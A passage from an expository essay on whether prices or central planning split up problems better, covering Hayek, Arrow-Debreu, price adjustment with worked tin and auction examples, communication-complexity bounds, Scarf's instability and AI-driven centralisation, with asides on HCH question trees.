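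Older businesses have had the most time to accumulate all this. According to QualityInfo's *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments*, establishments that had opened before March 1993 made up 14% of all private establishments in the United States in March 2025 but employed 38% of the workers. Those less than a year old made up 11% of establishments and employed 3% of the workers. A typical price therefore reflects the decisions of long-established organisations.

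A long history can also hurt a firm. Alchian notes that firms turn past successes into rules, and that some fail because they keep following those rules after conditions have changed. Still, price feedback is much more useful to a participant who will be around to act on it. The worker in HCH, by contrast, is asked only once and has no savings to lose, accounts to consult or customers to keep.

### When the knowledge can move to the centre

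The café owner's main asset is what she knows about her customers. If a computer could learn this and send it to a head office, the case for letting her decide would be weaker. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, and Zoë Hitzig, of OpenAI and the Harvard Society of Fellows, develop this idea in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025).

Their model has two local managers and a headquarters, such as two café managers and the head office of their franchise. First they decide together who will own the cafés. Then each makes an effort that no contract can specify in advance, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party the amount it adds, averaged over all the orders in which the three could have joined the business. Ownership matters because it determines what a manager could still earn if the others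 walked away.

Two quantities decide the outcome:

- λ (lambda) is the coordination multiplier. It is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together and not just one. If λ is 1, there is nothing to gain from joint direction.
- α (alpha) is local autonomy. It is the fraction of the value of her extra effort that a manager could realise alone with her own café, compared with working alongside headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

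The rest is short enough to follow by hand. Three parties can join in six orders. A manager joins before headquarters in three of them, and then she can only work alone, because the model doesn't allow two managers to cooperate without headquarters. In one order she joins when only headquarters is there, and in two she joins last. Write *v* for the value of a little more effort when she works with headquarters and one café, and *G* for its value when all three work together. Her reward for that extra effort is then

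central ownership: G/3 + λv/6

local ownership: G/3 + v/6 + αv/2

Under central ownership the last term is missing, since a manager who owns nothing can earn nothing alone. Central ownership gives her the greater reward if λ/6 is more than 1/6 + α/2, and multiplying by six gives

λ > 1 + 3α.

When this holds, central ownership yields more in total, because headquarters also has at least as much reason to make an effort. The condition requires joint direction to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable if a manager could realise a fifth of the value alone, and more than 2.5 times if she could realise half. Central ownership can also yield more below the threshold if the effort of headquarters matters enough.

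All this assumes that headquarters can use what it owns. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig next suppose that each café is worthless without its manager's knowledge, which she can't pass on. If headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager is present, it can run only one, so owning the second adds nothing. Central ownership then brings no gain but still reduces the manager's reward, so local ownership is better. This is their version of Hayek's argument for leaving decisions to the person on the spot.

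AI weakens the argument because it lets a company store and copy such knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to software that digitises old records, systems that learn experienced workers' habits from transcripts, and models that find patterns no person could have listed. Hayek's shipper knew about half-empty journeys, and a local shopkeeper knew which customer always wanted peppermint ice cream. Detailed sales data can now give a distant head office the same information or better. Once the knowledge can be transferred with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

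Headquarters may still be unable to take it all in. With *N* cafés, of which headquarters can process only *K*, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, a headquarters that can handle 20 of them needs a λ above 6. If AI lets it handle all 100, it needs a λ above about 1.2.

Hayek's main reason for decentralising, that some knowledge can't travel to a centre, doesn't apply to the question tree in HCH, because its workers are copies of one person and none starts with private knowledge that the others lack. The tree splits up the work only because each copy has too little time to process everything, and this reason gets weaker whenever a single AI model can take in more at once. The economic model also supports scepticism about question trees, because in it, the better the parts work under joint direction, the more valuable it is to have someone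 directing them all. But the model assumes that managers can't cooperate without headquarters. This excludes whatever two independent cafés could arrange between themselves through prices, so the model doesn't test markets against planning.

### Cookies, Walmart and the other side

The evidence that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig review comes mostly from older information technology. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said that a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". From 1987 Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers came to decide which items each store would stock and how many. Shop managers in both companies did not need to understand the plan because people at headquarters, using software,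 did.

American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. The four largest firms' share of retail sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Studies also find that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger, much more in sales than in headcount. These trends fit the theory, but a large firm can leave many decisions to its branches, and growing concentration may have other causes. For AI itself, the main example is Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a language model made every key decision for a small online shop but failed to make a profit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig can imagine a future version doing much better, but concede that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

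Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also name several forces that could keep decisions local. Some knowledge may be hard to write down, such as what a person reads in a customer's face, and rare cases leave little data to learn from. Distance matters even if machines make all the decisions, because a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth and a trading program may have only milliseconds to act. Contracts between machines also won't cover every situation, so whoever is on the spot may still need the right to decide. Competition and privacy law can stop companies from pooling data or merging, and people may want a human judge or therapist. They think the technical barriers to centralizing decisions will affect a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, though they acknowledge that the change may be slow and uneven, and that local decisions can work better in turbulent times.

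## The mathematics of splitting a problem by prices, 1951–1974

Hayek claimed in 1945 that prices can bring a market to the solution a single mind with all the facts might have reached, but he offered no proof. In 1951 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu separately worked out conditions under which a version of the claim is true. Other researchers later used prices to divide up large calculations and measured how much communication this takes.

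### The two welfare theorems

Arrow and Debreu judged allocations by *Pareto efficiency*. An allocation is Pareto efficient if no other use of the same resources would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

According to the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. In a competitive equilibrium, everybody does as well as they can at the going prices, and supply matches demand for every good. The theorem assumes that all buyers and sellers take prices as given, which excludes monopolists. It also assumes that everything people care about has a price, which excludes a factory that pays nothing for dirtying its neighbours' laundry with smoke. Finally, it assumes that everyone always wants a little more of something.

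The proof is short if people only trade goods that already exist. Suppose the same goods could be shared out differently so that Anna was better off and nobody was worse off. Anna's new bundle must cost more than she could have afforded, or she would have bought it. Everybody else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, because if they could have got something equally good for less, they would have used the money left over to buy something better. So the new bundles together cost more than the old ones. But they contain the same goods at the same prices, so the total can't have changed, and no such arrangement exists.

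Conversely, the second theorem shows that any Pareto efficient allocation can be a market equilibrium if a government first redistributes what people own in the right way. This requires stronger assumptions than the first theorem. People must like mixtures at least as much as extremes, and a production plan must work equally well at half its size, which isn't true of a car factory.

Neither theorem requires private owners. Arrow (2008), in *George Dantzig in the development of economic analysis*, recalls that the market socialists of Lange's time accepted that competitive equilibrium was efficient. They argued that real capitalism was far from such an equilibrium, because of monopolies and unpriced side effects, and that a socialist economy could reach one with the right rules for its managers.

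The theorems also don't explain how a market would find the right prices. In a paper read in Chicago in December 1952, Arrow and Debreu proved that an equilibrium exists under very general conditions, for instance if everybody starts out with some of every good. Their proof doesn't show that trading leads to that equilibrium.

Pareto efficiency is a weak standard, since an allocation in which one person owns nearly everything can meet it. A company or a question tree has a single purpose, so its goal can instead be the largest possible total. Prices can sometimes be used to find that total too.

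### Ten tonnes of tin

Suppose two workshops in the same company share 10 tonnes of tin. With *x* tonnes, the first produces output worth 20*x* − *x*², in thousands of dollars. With *y* tonnes, the second produces output worth 12*y* − *y*²/2. In both, each extra tonne is worth less than the one before. Head office wants the split with the largest total value, but each workshop knows only its own formula.

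A standard technique, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, is to put a price *p* on the shared resource. Charge each workshop for the tin it uses, and credit the company with the value of the 10 tonnes. The total becomes

(20*x* − *x*² − *px*) + (12*y* − *y*²/2 − *py*) + 10*p*.

If the workshops use exactly 10 tonnes, the charges and the credit cancel, and the total is the same as before. But *x* appears only in the first bracket and *y* only in the second. Once the price is known, each workshop can maximise its own bracket without any information about the other.

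The first workshop should take tin until one more tonne is worth just what it costs, which happens when 20 − 2*x* = *p*, so it asks for *x* = (20 − *p*)/2. The second asks for *y* = 12 − *p*. Neither can ask for less than zero. The two requests add up to 10 tonnes when the price is 8, with *x* = 6 and *y* = 4. The total value is 84 + 40 = 124, compared with 122.5 for an equal split.

The price also makes it possible to prove that 124 is the maximum. At a price of 8, the first workshop's surplus after paying for its tin is at most 84 − 48 = 36, and the second's is at most 40 − 32 = 8. However the company splits the tin, the workshops pay 80 for it in total, so no split can be worth more than 36 + 8 + 80 = 124. Each workshop can check its own figure, and the office only has to add them up. Prices like this are called *supporting prices* when each participant, choosing only for itself, picks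 its part of the best overall allocation.

The price of 8 is also what a little more tin would be worth to the company, per tonne. If there were 30 tonnes, the workshops would want only 22 even for free, so the right price would be zero. Arrow shows that the same method works for many industries sharing many inputs. Each industry maximises its own profit, and the input prices are the Lagrange multipliers.

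### Finding the price

The office can't calculate the price of 8 directly, because it doesn't know the formulas. It can use *price adjustment*, as Lange's board did, and change the price each round in proportion to the excess demand. The table starts from a price of 4 and compares adding half the excess demand to the price each round with adding twice the excess demand.

| Round | Price, adding half the excess | Excess demand (tonnes) | Price, adding twice the excess | Excess demand (tonnes) |
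|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 1.5 | 16 | −8 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 0.38 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 7.94 | 0.09 | 24 | −10 |
| 5 | 7.98 | 0.02 | 4 | 6 |

With the smaller step, the gap between the price and 8 shrinks to a quarter of its size each round. It never closes completely, so an office that stops at 7.94 still has orders for 0.09 tonnes more tin than it can supply. With the larger step, the price returns to 4 after four changes and repeats the same cycle for ever. The workshops, the formulas and the amount of tin are the same in both cases.

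The step size matters because raising the price by 1 reduces total orders by 1.5 tonnes, as long as both workshops are ordering some tin. If the office raises the price by *k* times the excess, each round multiplies the gap between the price and 8 by 1 − 1.5*k*. With a *k* of 2/3, the price goes from 4 to 8 in one step. With a *k* of 4/3, it alternates between 4 and 12. To choose the best *k* in advance, the office would need to know how strongly the workshops respond to prices, which is part of the information it hoped to do without.

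The office could learn this from the orders, which were 16 tonnes at a price of 4 and 11.5 tonnes at a price of 7. If it assumes that orders fall in a straight line as the price rises, it can work out that the right price is 8. It never has to learn either value formula, and it couldn't fully work them out from the orders anyway. For example, the first workshop's orders would be the same if it also earned a million dollars from something that uses no tin.

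### Dantzig, Wolfe and the plan that no price produces

Real planning problems have thousands of variables. Many of them are *linear programs*, in which the planner maximises a sum of quantities, each multiplied by a fixed number, subject to limits on other sums of the same kind. In 1947 the American mathematician George Dantzig found an effective way to solve them, the simplex method. According to Arrow, the economist Leonid Hurwicz helped bring this about. Hurwicz had heard about Dantzig's problem from one colleague and about a ship-routing problem from another, Tjalling Koopmans. He told Arrow that he hadn't fully understood either problem, but could see that they were similar.

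A conference that Koopmans organised in 1949 made clear that each linear program has a set of numbers that economists would recognise as prices. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had found the same result in 1939, though he could solve only very small problems. According to Arrow, the Soviet authorities stopped his work because it resembled "bourgeois" economics, and he couldn't publish a full account until 1959. The result supports Lange's view that prices don't require markets. Bowles taught linear programming to future planners in Havana in the late 1960s and used it to advise Cuba's Ministry of Sugar.

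Dantzig and his colleague Philip Wolfe published a method for splitting up large linear programs in 1960. In *The Decomposition Algorithm for Linear Programs*, Dantzig and Wolfe (1961) describe solving the large program by repeatedly solving a sequence of small ones. The method is often used when each part of the problem has its own variables and only shared limits connect the parts, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Dantzig-Wolfe decomposition*. In Dantzig's textbook example, reproduced in the GAMS model *Decomposition Principle*, a central agency needs tanker services and a subcontractor handles all the shipping details.

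Suppose that, in a linear version of the tin problem, a tonne is always worth 5 to the first workshop, which can use at most 6 tonnes, and always worth 3 to the second, which can use at most 8.

1. The office starts with a price of zero. The first workshop proposes to use 6 tonnes, for a value of 30, and the second proposes 8 tonnes, for a value of 24.
2. The proposals need 14 tonnes and there are only 10. The office looks for the best mixture of proposals that fits, and finds that it should accept the first in full and carry out half of the second.
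3. Any extra tin would now go to the second workshop, where a tonne is worth 3, so the office announces a price of 3.
4. At that price the first workshop repeats its proposal, and the second can't make a profit or a loss whatever it does. No new proposal would raise the total, so the office stops. It tells the first workshop to use 6 tonnes and the second to use 4.

The office had to give an order at the end because no price could ensure that the second workshop chose 4 tonnes. At a price just below 3, the workshop wants 8 tonnes. Just above 3, it wants none, and at exactly 3 it has no reason to choose 4 over any other amount. *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies* shows that often no prices exist that would lead a company's divisions to choose independently what is best for the whole company.

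So in linear problems the coordinator does more than announce prices. It keeps the earlier proposals, learns what each is worth and decides how to combine them. It still doesn't need to know how the workshops use tin. *An Infeasibility-Pricing Decomposition Method for Linear Programs* is closer to the first tin example. The parts submit their solutions, and the coordinator adjusts the prices according to how far the solutions fail to fit together, much as a market would.

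The methods seemed to meet Mises's objection that planners could never collect all the data they needed, since the data could stay with the firms. But *Man-machine planning* (Kornai, 1969) reports from experience that all the methods approached the best solution slowly. János Kornai and Tamás Lipták were trying to make planning in Hungary more rational, and their computers couldn't even run the simplex method, so they used an approximation. Arrow concludes that none of these proposals found significant use in national planning on either side of the Iron Curtain.

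### Who sets up the problem

In the first tin example, the office asks the workshops the same question every round and adds up their answers. This is enough because three facts were settled beforehand: tin is the only thing the workshops share, there are 10 tonnes of it, and the value to the company is the sum of the two workshops' separate values. If fumes from the first workshop spoiled the second one's cans, the method would still arrive at a price of 8, but that price would be wrong.

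Whoever sets up such a calculation must therefore understand how the parts are connected, though not what happens inside them. Arrow gives an example of how this can go wrong. In the 1960s Hollis Chenery, an economist who advised governments on development, built an influential model with Alan Strout to estimate how much foreign aid poor countries needed. They assumed that exchange rates and interest rates were rigid, and drew much of their data from South Korea. Korea's success in exporting then showed that the assumption was too strict, which more rounds of calculation couldn't have revealed.

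In a market, by contrast, nobody writes down the whole problem. Who owns what and which goods people trade determine where one participant's part ends and another's begins. This supports the argument from markets, but the first welfare theorem applies only if this division leaves no important side effects without a price.

The person at the top of a question tree has to set up the problem herself, as in the number puzzle, and then interpret answers in words that may not fit together. By contrast, when the workshops' orders don't fit together, the excess demand shows both the mismatch and which way to change the price.

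A question tree could use prices for some tasks. A worker with 1,000 minutes to divide among several subquestions could announce a price per minute and ask how many minutes each would need at that price. A new copy could answer each time, just as in the tin example a workshop's order at a price of 7 doesn't depend on what it ordered at 4. But the workshop knows what tin is worth to it from working with it, while a new copy in HCH knows only what its question contains and what every other copy knows. It would have to judge how much ten more minutes on its subquestion would improve the final answer, which requires knowing how the final answer depends on that subquestion.

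The two arrangements belong to different branches of theory. In *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, Varaiya (1972) reviews mathematical work on groups whose members share a goal but have only partial information and control. He sorts this work into team theory, systems modelled on the competitive economy, and hierarchies. HCH resembles a team arranged as a hierarchy, so theorems about competitive economies don't automatically apply to it.

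### Counting the numbers in a message

Hayek had marvelled at how little people in a market need to know. Hurwicz made it possible to measure this, and his work grew into the field of mechanism design. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the field, in 1960 he defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages to each other or to a message centre, and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome, such as who gets which goods. Economists could then compare a market with any other mechanism by the size of the messages each needs.

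Their measure is easiest to understand through a test of a proposed allocation, which Nisan and Segal (2006) describe in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*. An all-knowing announcer has to convince an outsider that the allocation is efficient. The announcer publishes a message, and each participant accepts or rejects it knowing only their own preferences. If everybody accepts, the outsider must be able to conclude that the allocation is efficient. The size of the mechanism is the number of independent real numbers in the message.

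For a market, the message consists of the prices and everybody's trades. Suppose 1,000 people trade 50 goods. Only relative prices matter, so 49 numbers are enough for the prices. Each person's trades take another 49, because their budget determines their trade in the last good. The last person's trades follow from everyone else's, so the total is 49 + 999 × 49 = 49,000 numbers. In general, *n* people trading *L* goods need *n*(*L* − 1). If everybody instead described all their preferences, no finite list of numbers would be enough in general, because a person may rank bundles of 50 goods in endlessly many ways.

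Hurwicz, in work he developed further in 1972, and Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, in 1974, asked whether any other mechanism could work with fewer numbers than a market. The tin example shows why it wouldn't work for the announcer to leave out the price and propose only "6 tonnes and 4 tonnes".

A second company, where tin is slightly more valuable, might have workshops that produce 21*x* − *x*² and 13*y* − *y*²/2. Its best split is also 6 and 4, but its price is 9. If the message contains only the split, all four workshops must accept it, since it is correct for both companies. If the first workshop of the original company is then paired with the second workshop of the new one, each still accepts 6 and 4 because it knows only its own formula. But the best split for this pair is about 5.67 and 4.33, so the outsider would wrongly conclude that 6 and 4 is best. The message must therefore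 contain something that distinguishes the two companies, such as the price.

The message needs only two numbers, the price and the first workshop's share, because the second workshop gets the rest. Each workshop checks that its last tonne is worth exactly the price. If the formulas can vary freely enough, each combination of price and share needs its own message, so a smaller message would not be enough.

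Nisan and Segal prove more generally that any communication guaranteed to find the allocation with the highest total value must also reveal supporting prices, even if all the participants are honest and nobody set out to use prices. In the economies that Hurwicz, Mount and Reiter studied, one price per good is enough. When goods are complements, each combination of goods may need a separate price. The theorem applies to knowledge that different participants hold privately, so it doesn't imply that a tree of identical copies must produce prices.

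### What "fewest" means

As Nisan and Segal summarise the result, a competitive market verifies efficient allocations with the smallest possible messages. This holds in economies that meet the assumptions of the second welfare theorem, and among mechanisms that meet a technical continuity condition. Without that condition, someone could alternate the digits of a price of 8.25 and a quantity of 6.10 to make the single number 86.2150, and claim to have halved the message. A tiny error in the combined number could then cause a large error in the price, because 86.9999 stands for a price of 8.99 and 87.0000 for a price of 8.00.

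Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, shows that Mount and Reiter's result is true under some definitions of informational efficiency and false under others, though he argues that it holds under the most appealing one. J. S. Jordan later proved that the market is the only mechanism of minimal size that leaves nobody worse off than if they hadn't taken part. *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004) extends the result about minimal size from trade to economies with production.

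The measure doesn't count the rounds it takes to find the message. Checking a price of 8 and a share of 6 takes one round. If the office starts at a price of 4 and adds half the excess demand each round, it needs five price changes to get within 0.01 of the right price. With the larger step, it never gets there. Hurwicz, Mount and Reiter showed that a market needs little communication once it is in equilibrium. Their claim is narrower than Hayek's, because he was interested in how people adjust when tin becomes scarce.

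The minimum also assumes that people answer honestly. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, find that a mechanism generally needs larger messages if each participant sends whatever serves them best, given what the others send. The first workshop has a reason to answer dishonestly if it keeps its surplus. If it orders 4.5 tonnes whatever the price, the price falls to 6.5 and the second workshop takes the other 5.5 tonnes. The first workshop's surplus rises from 36 to 40.5, while the total value to the company falls from 124 to about 120.6. The orders still add up to exactly 10 tonnes, so head office has no sign that anything is wrong.

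## Problems that prices do not split well, 1960–2026

In the tin example, head office could always find the right price by adjusting it in small enough steps. Herbert Scarf's *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (1960) describes an economy of three people and three goods in which prices never settle, however small the steps.

### Bread, butter and jam

Scarf numbers the three goods, but they could be bread, butter and jam. One person owns a kilo of bread and wants equal amounts of bread and butter. Another owns a kilo of butter and wants equal amounts of butter and jam. The third owns a kilo of jam and wants equal amounts of jam and bread. The only equilibrium is when all three prices are the same. Each person then sells half a kilo of their own good and buys half a kilo of the other good they want, and nothing is left over.

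Suppose instead that bread costs 2 a kilo while butter and jam cost 1 each. The bread owner's kilo is worth 2, and a kilo each of bread and butter would cost 3, so he can afford two thirds of a kilo of each. He sells the other third of his bread. The jam owner can afford a third of a kilo each of jam and bread, so he buys that third. Bread costs twice as much as butter or jam when it should cost the same, but its price does not change because there is no shortage or surplus of it. Butter is short by a sixth of a kilo and there is a sixth of a kilo too much jam, so butter gets more expensive and jam gets cheaper.

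If every price keeps changing in proportion to its shortage or surplus, the prices go round like this:

| Bread | Butter | Jam | Shortage of | Surplus of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | butter | jam |
| 1.65 | 1.65 | 0.73 | butter | bread |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | jam | bread |
| 0.73 | 1.65 | 1.65 | jam | butter |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | bread | butter |
| 1.65 | 0.73 | 1.65 | bread | jam |
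| 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | butter | jam |

Scarf's proof uses two quantities that stay constant as the prices change. The sum of the squares of the prices is 6 in every row, apart from rounding, and the product of the prices is always 2. Three equal prices whose squares add up to 6 would have a product of about 2.83, so the prices can never become equal.

The example is extreme, because these people won't accept even a little more jam in place of butter. Scarf therefore adds a class of examples in which people can partly substitute one good for another and may start with some of every good. Prices in these examples also move away from the equilibrium, even when they start close to it. He concludes that instability is probably fairly common, but leaves open what this means for real economies. Real prices might circle this way, the adjustment rule might describe price changes poorly, or people's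 wants might fit together better than in his examples.

*Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) reports an experiment in which people traded the three goods in a double auction, where buyers and sellers make their own offers and no board announces a price. Average prices circled in the direction Scarf's model predicts, and they settled in the versions where the model predicts that they settle.

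### What a reliable rule needs to know

Some adjustment rules do always reach an equilibrium, but they use more information. In *Effective Price Mechanisms*, Simon and Saari (1978) studied rules that resemble Newton's method for solving equations. (This is Carl Simon, not Herbert Simon.) Besides the shortage or surplus of each good, these rules use the *marginal* excess demands, which are how much each shortage or surplus would change if any one price rose slightly. Head office did this on a small scale when it used two rounds of orders to work out how strongly the workshops respond to the price of tin.

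With one relative price, a Newton-like rule needs one number more than ordinary price adjustment. With 50 goods there are 49 relative prices, so ordinary price adjustment uses 49 numbers in each round, and a Newton-like rule needs another 49 × 49 = 2,401. Simon and Saari prove that no rule can always converge with substantially less information. The extra numbers describe how the parts of the economy are connected, such as how a change in the price of jam would affect the shortage of bread. Nobody needed that kind of knowledge in Hayek's account of the tin shortage.

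Scarf mentions that simple price adjustment is safe if there are only two goods, but this applies to prices that change continuously, and a real board changes them in steps. Saari (1985), in *Iterative Price Mechanisms*, proves that no step-by-step rule based on a finite amount of information about excess demand works in every economy, even with two goods.

Kumar and Shubik (2004), in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, find that the same equilibrium can be unstable under one adjustment rule and stable under another. Someone could therefore choose a rule to suit a particular economy, but only if they knew something about that economy.

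Simple adjustment also works in whole classes of markets. In the most important class, all goods are *gross substitutes*, meaning that when one price rises, people want more of every other good. If tea gets more expensive, for example, they buy more coffee. Scarf's economy does not meet this condition because when bread gets more expensive, the jam owner can afford less of her jam-and-bread mixture and so wants less jam. Economists had proved by 1959 that prices always settle when all goods are gross substitutes. Scarf reports that nobody had found a substantially different general condition that also guaranteed this.

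### Two items and two bidders

Sometimes no right prices exist. This can happen with *complementarity*, where things are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, like a left and right shoe.

Suppose a seller has two items, A and B. Bidder 1 values the pair at 3 and either item alone at 0. Bidder 2 values either item at 2 and gains nothing from a second. Giving both items to bidder 1 creates a value of 3 and every other allocation creates at most 2, so bidder 1 should get both. To keep bidder 2 from buying anything, each item must cost at least 2. But then the pair costs at least 4, which is more than bidder 1 will pay, so no prices for A and B would lead both bidders to choose the best allocation.

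A seller who tries price adjustment anyway gets stuck around 1.50. Just below that price, bidder 1 wants both items and bidder 2 wants one, so a price has to go up. Just above it, bidder 1 wants nothing and bidder 2 still wants only one item, so the other goes unsold and its price has to come down. If the seller gives up and lets bidder 2 have an item, a third of the possible value is lost, even though both bidders answered honestly and fully understood their own interests.

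The obvious remedy is to price the pair separately. The seller could offer bidder 1 the pair for 2.50, and ask bidder 2 for 2.20 whether he takes one item or both. Bidder 1 then buys the pair, bidder 2 buys nothing, and the seller couldn't earn more by selling to bidder 2 instead. This takes three prices for each bidder: for A, for B and for both. With three items there are seven combinations to price, and with 40 there are more than a trillion.

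### A price for every combination

Nisan and Segal proved that any procedure guaranteed to find the best allocation must reveal supporting prices. When bidders' values can follow any pattern, those prices contain at least as many numbers as a full description of one bidder's values, so no procedure can guarantee the best allocation with less communication.

An example with two items, A and B, shows why. Suppose bidder 1 values A at 1, B at 2 and the pair at 5, while bidder 2 values A at 3, B at 4 and the pair at 5. Every allocation of both items then has a total value of 5.

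| Bidder 1 gets | Worth to bidder 1 | Worth of the rest to bidder 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| A and B | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A second pair of bidders differs from the first in only two numbers. The new bidder 1 values A at 1.50 and the new bidder 2 values B at 3.50, so all the totals are still 5. If an announcer could use the same message to prove to both pairs that some allocation is best, the bidders would still accept that message after swapping partners, like the workshops of the two tin companies.

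But when the new bidder 1 meets the old bidder 2, giving A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2 is worth 5.50, and every other allocation is worth 5. When the old bidder 1 meets the new bidder 2, the same allocation is worth 4.50, and every other allocation is worth 5. No allocation is best in both cases, so the message would lead to the wrong allocation in at least one of them. The announcer therefore needs a different message whenever the value of any combination is different, so the message must have room for a number for every combination. With 30 items, that is more than a billion numbers.

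Settling for a good allocation instead of the best one does little to reduce how much data bidders must send. With two bidders, a seller can secure at least half of the possible value by auctioning everything as a single lot, because no allocation can be worth more than the sum of what each would pay for the whole lot. Nisan and Segal prove that guaranteeing more than half with 40 items may require the bidders to send about 16 gigabytes of data, and calculate that typing this much would take 164 years without a break. For some patterns of values, bidders must send nearly as much data on average as in the worst case.

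Less communication can be enough when people know beforehand what kind of values the bidders have. If everyone knows that the items are substitutes, one price per item is enough, and the bidders can find those prices with a modest amount of communication. If the items are identical, a close approximation takes very little. If each item adds less the more a bidder already has, finding the best allocation can still take an enormous number of messages, but handing out the items one at a time to whichever bidder gains most from the next one secures half of the best possible value. Nisan and Segal think that anybody who proposes an auction design should have to say for which kinds of values it works well. The bidders can't do this for the designer, since each of them knows only their own values.

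### How long it takes to work out the prices

Even if supporting prices exist and all the facts are in one place, calculating the prices may take too long. In 2009 the computer scientists Xi Chen, Decheng Dai, Ye Du and Shang-Hua Teng proved that equilibrium prices are hard to find even in markets with fairly simple preferences, where a person's total satisfaction is the sum of what each good contributes and each extra unit of a good adds no more than the last. A fast method for finding these prices would also give a fast method for solving a large family of other problems, known as PPAD. Solutions to these problems always exist, but nobody knew how to find them quickly.

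This is a problem for markets as well as for planners, because if real traders always found such prices quickly, a computer could find them quickly too by simulating the traders.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimates how long a planner would need. Even in a linear program, which is an easy case, the best guarantee Shalizi knew of for the number of steps was proportional to

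(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/ε),

where *n* is the number of quantities to decide, *m* is the number of limits on them and ε is the error the planner will tolerate. If *n* and *m* both grow a thousandfold, the calculation takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumes that a computer could solve a problem of that size in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With only a thousand locations, the plan has to set 12 billion quantities, and computing it once would take about a thousand years. A rougher plan would save little time, because computing time depends only logarithmically on the permitted error. Lange wanted planners to announce prices and leave the quantities to managers, but as far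 as Shalizi knows, calculating the best prices takes just as long as calculating the best plan.

The planner could save a lot of time by splitting the problem into many small problems and ignoring most of the connections between them. Shalizi points out that each small problem would then belong to something very much like a firm, and the mistakes these firms made by ignoring each other would look very much like the disorder of a market. Prices correct the worst of these mistakes, but they generally don't carry enough information for everyone to arrive quickly at one correct set of prices.

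People in real markets mostly deal with each other one at a time. In *Hayek Enriched by Complexity Enriched by Hayek*, Axtell criticises standard equilibrium theory for leaving this out and having everybody respond only to economy-wide prices. Shalizi cites another result of Axtell's, that trading in pairs can get close to an equilibrium in a time proportional to *n*² log(1/ε). A thousandfold larger economy then takes a million times as long, far less than 30 billion times. But the outcome depends on the order in which people meet, so the same people starting with the same goods could reach a different final allocation.

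Fixed costs cause trouble for both planners and markets. Every flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs fuel, a crew and a runway however few people are on board, so a plan can't provide a tenth of a flight for a tenth of the cost. Shalizi knew of no general-purpose method for finding the best plan in such cases. Markets with large fixed costs tend to produce monopolies, to which the welfare theorems don't apply. *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?*, a short note that Shalizi describes as "seriously underbaked", suggests that decentralising may just move the difficulty. The theory needs a market for every good in every possible circumstance, so instead of one planner having too much to calculate, many traders might have too many markets to follow.

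### What changed in October and November 2026

AI systems have since settled some of the open questions behind these arguments. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists several results on linear programming from papers that OpenAI released on 24 November 2026. One is a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, which means that the number of arithmetic operations it needs doesn't grow with the number of digits in the data. Earlier methods already solved linear programs in polynomial time, but their number of operations could grow in this way. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts) explains the background.

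This is a major result in mathematics, but it changes little for planners. The thousand years came from the number of products and places. The digits and the required accuracy mattered less, because ten times the accuracy takes only a little more computation in Shalizi's formula. A strongly polynomial algorithm can still take far too long with 12 billion quantities, and it doesn't apply to fixed costs or to complementary items that can't be divided.

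Another result concerns Dantzig's simplex method, which in its textbook form walks along the edges of a many-sided shape from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. OpenAI's models proved that in some shapes even the shortest walk between two corners is too long for any method that walks this way to be fast. Huiberts sees little practical significance in this. The smallest such shape the construction yields has an astronomical number of dimensions, and working software doesn't stick to the exact corners. If the program first shifts the problem's limits slightly, versions of the simplex method provably run in polynomial time.

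A month earlier, OpenAI's models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. This conjecture held that a standard logic problem takes exponential time, and researchers had used it to argue that many other problems are slow to solve. Any estimate for markets that relied on it has lost its support. However, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the refutation doesn't show that P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The 2009 result about equilibrium prices still holds because it doesn't assume the hypothesis. It shows that one problem is at least as hard as a family of others, however hard those turn out to be.

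The results on instability and communication don't depend on any conjecture about computing time. The prices of bread, butter and jam would cycle even if every calculation were instantaneous. Nisan and Segal's bound is on the number of messages people have to send, which faster algorithms can't reduce.

### An auction that checked what fits together

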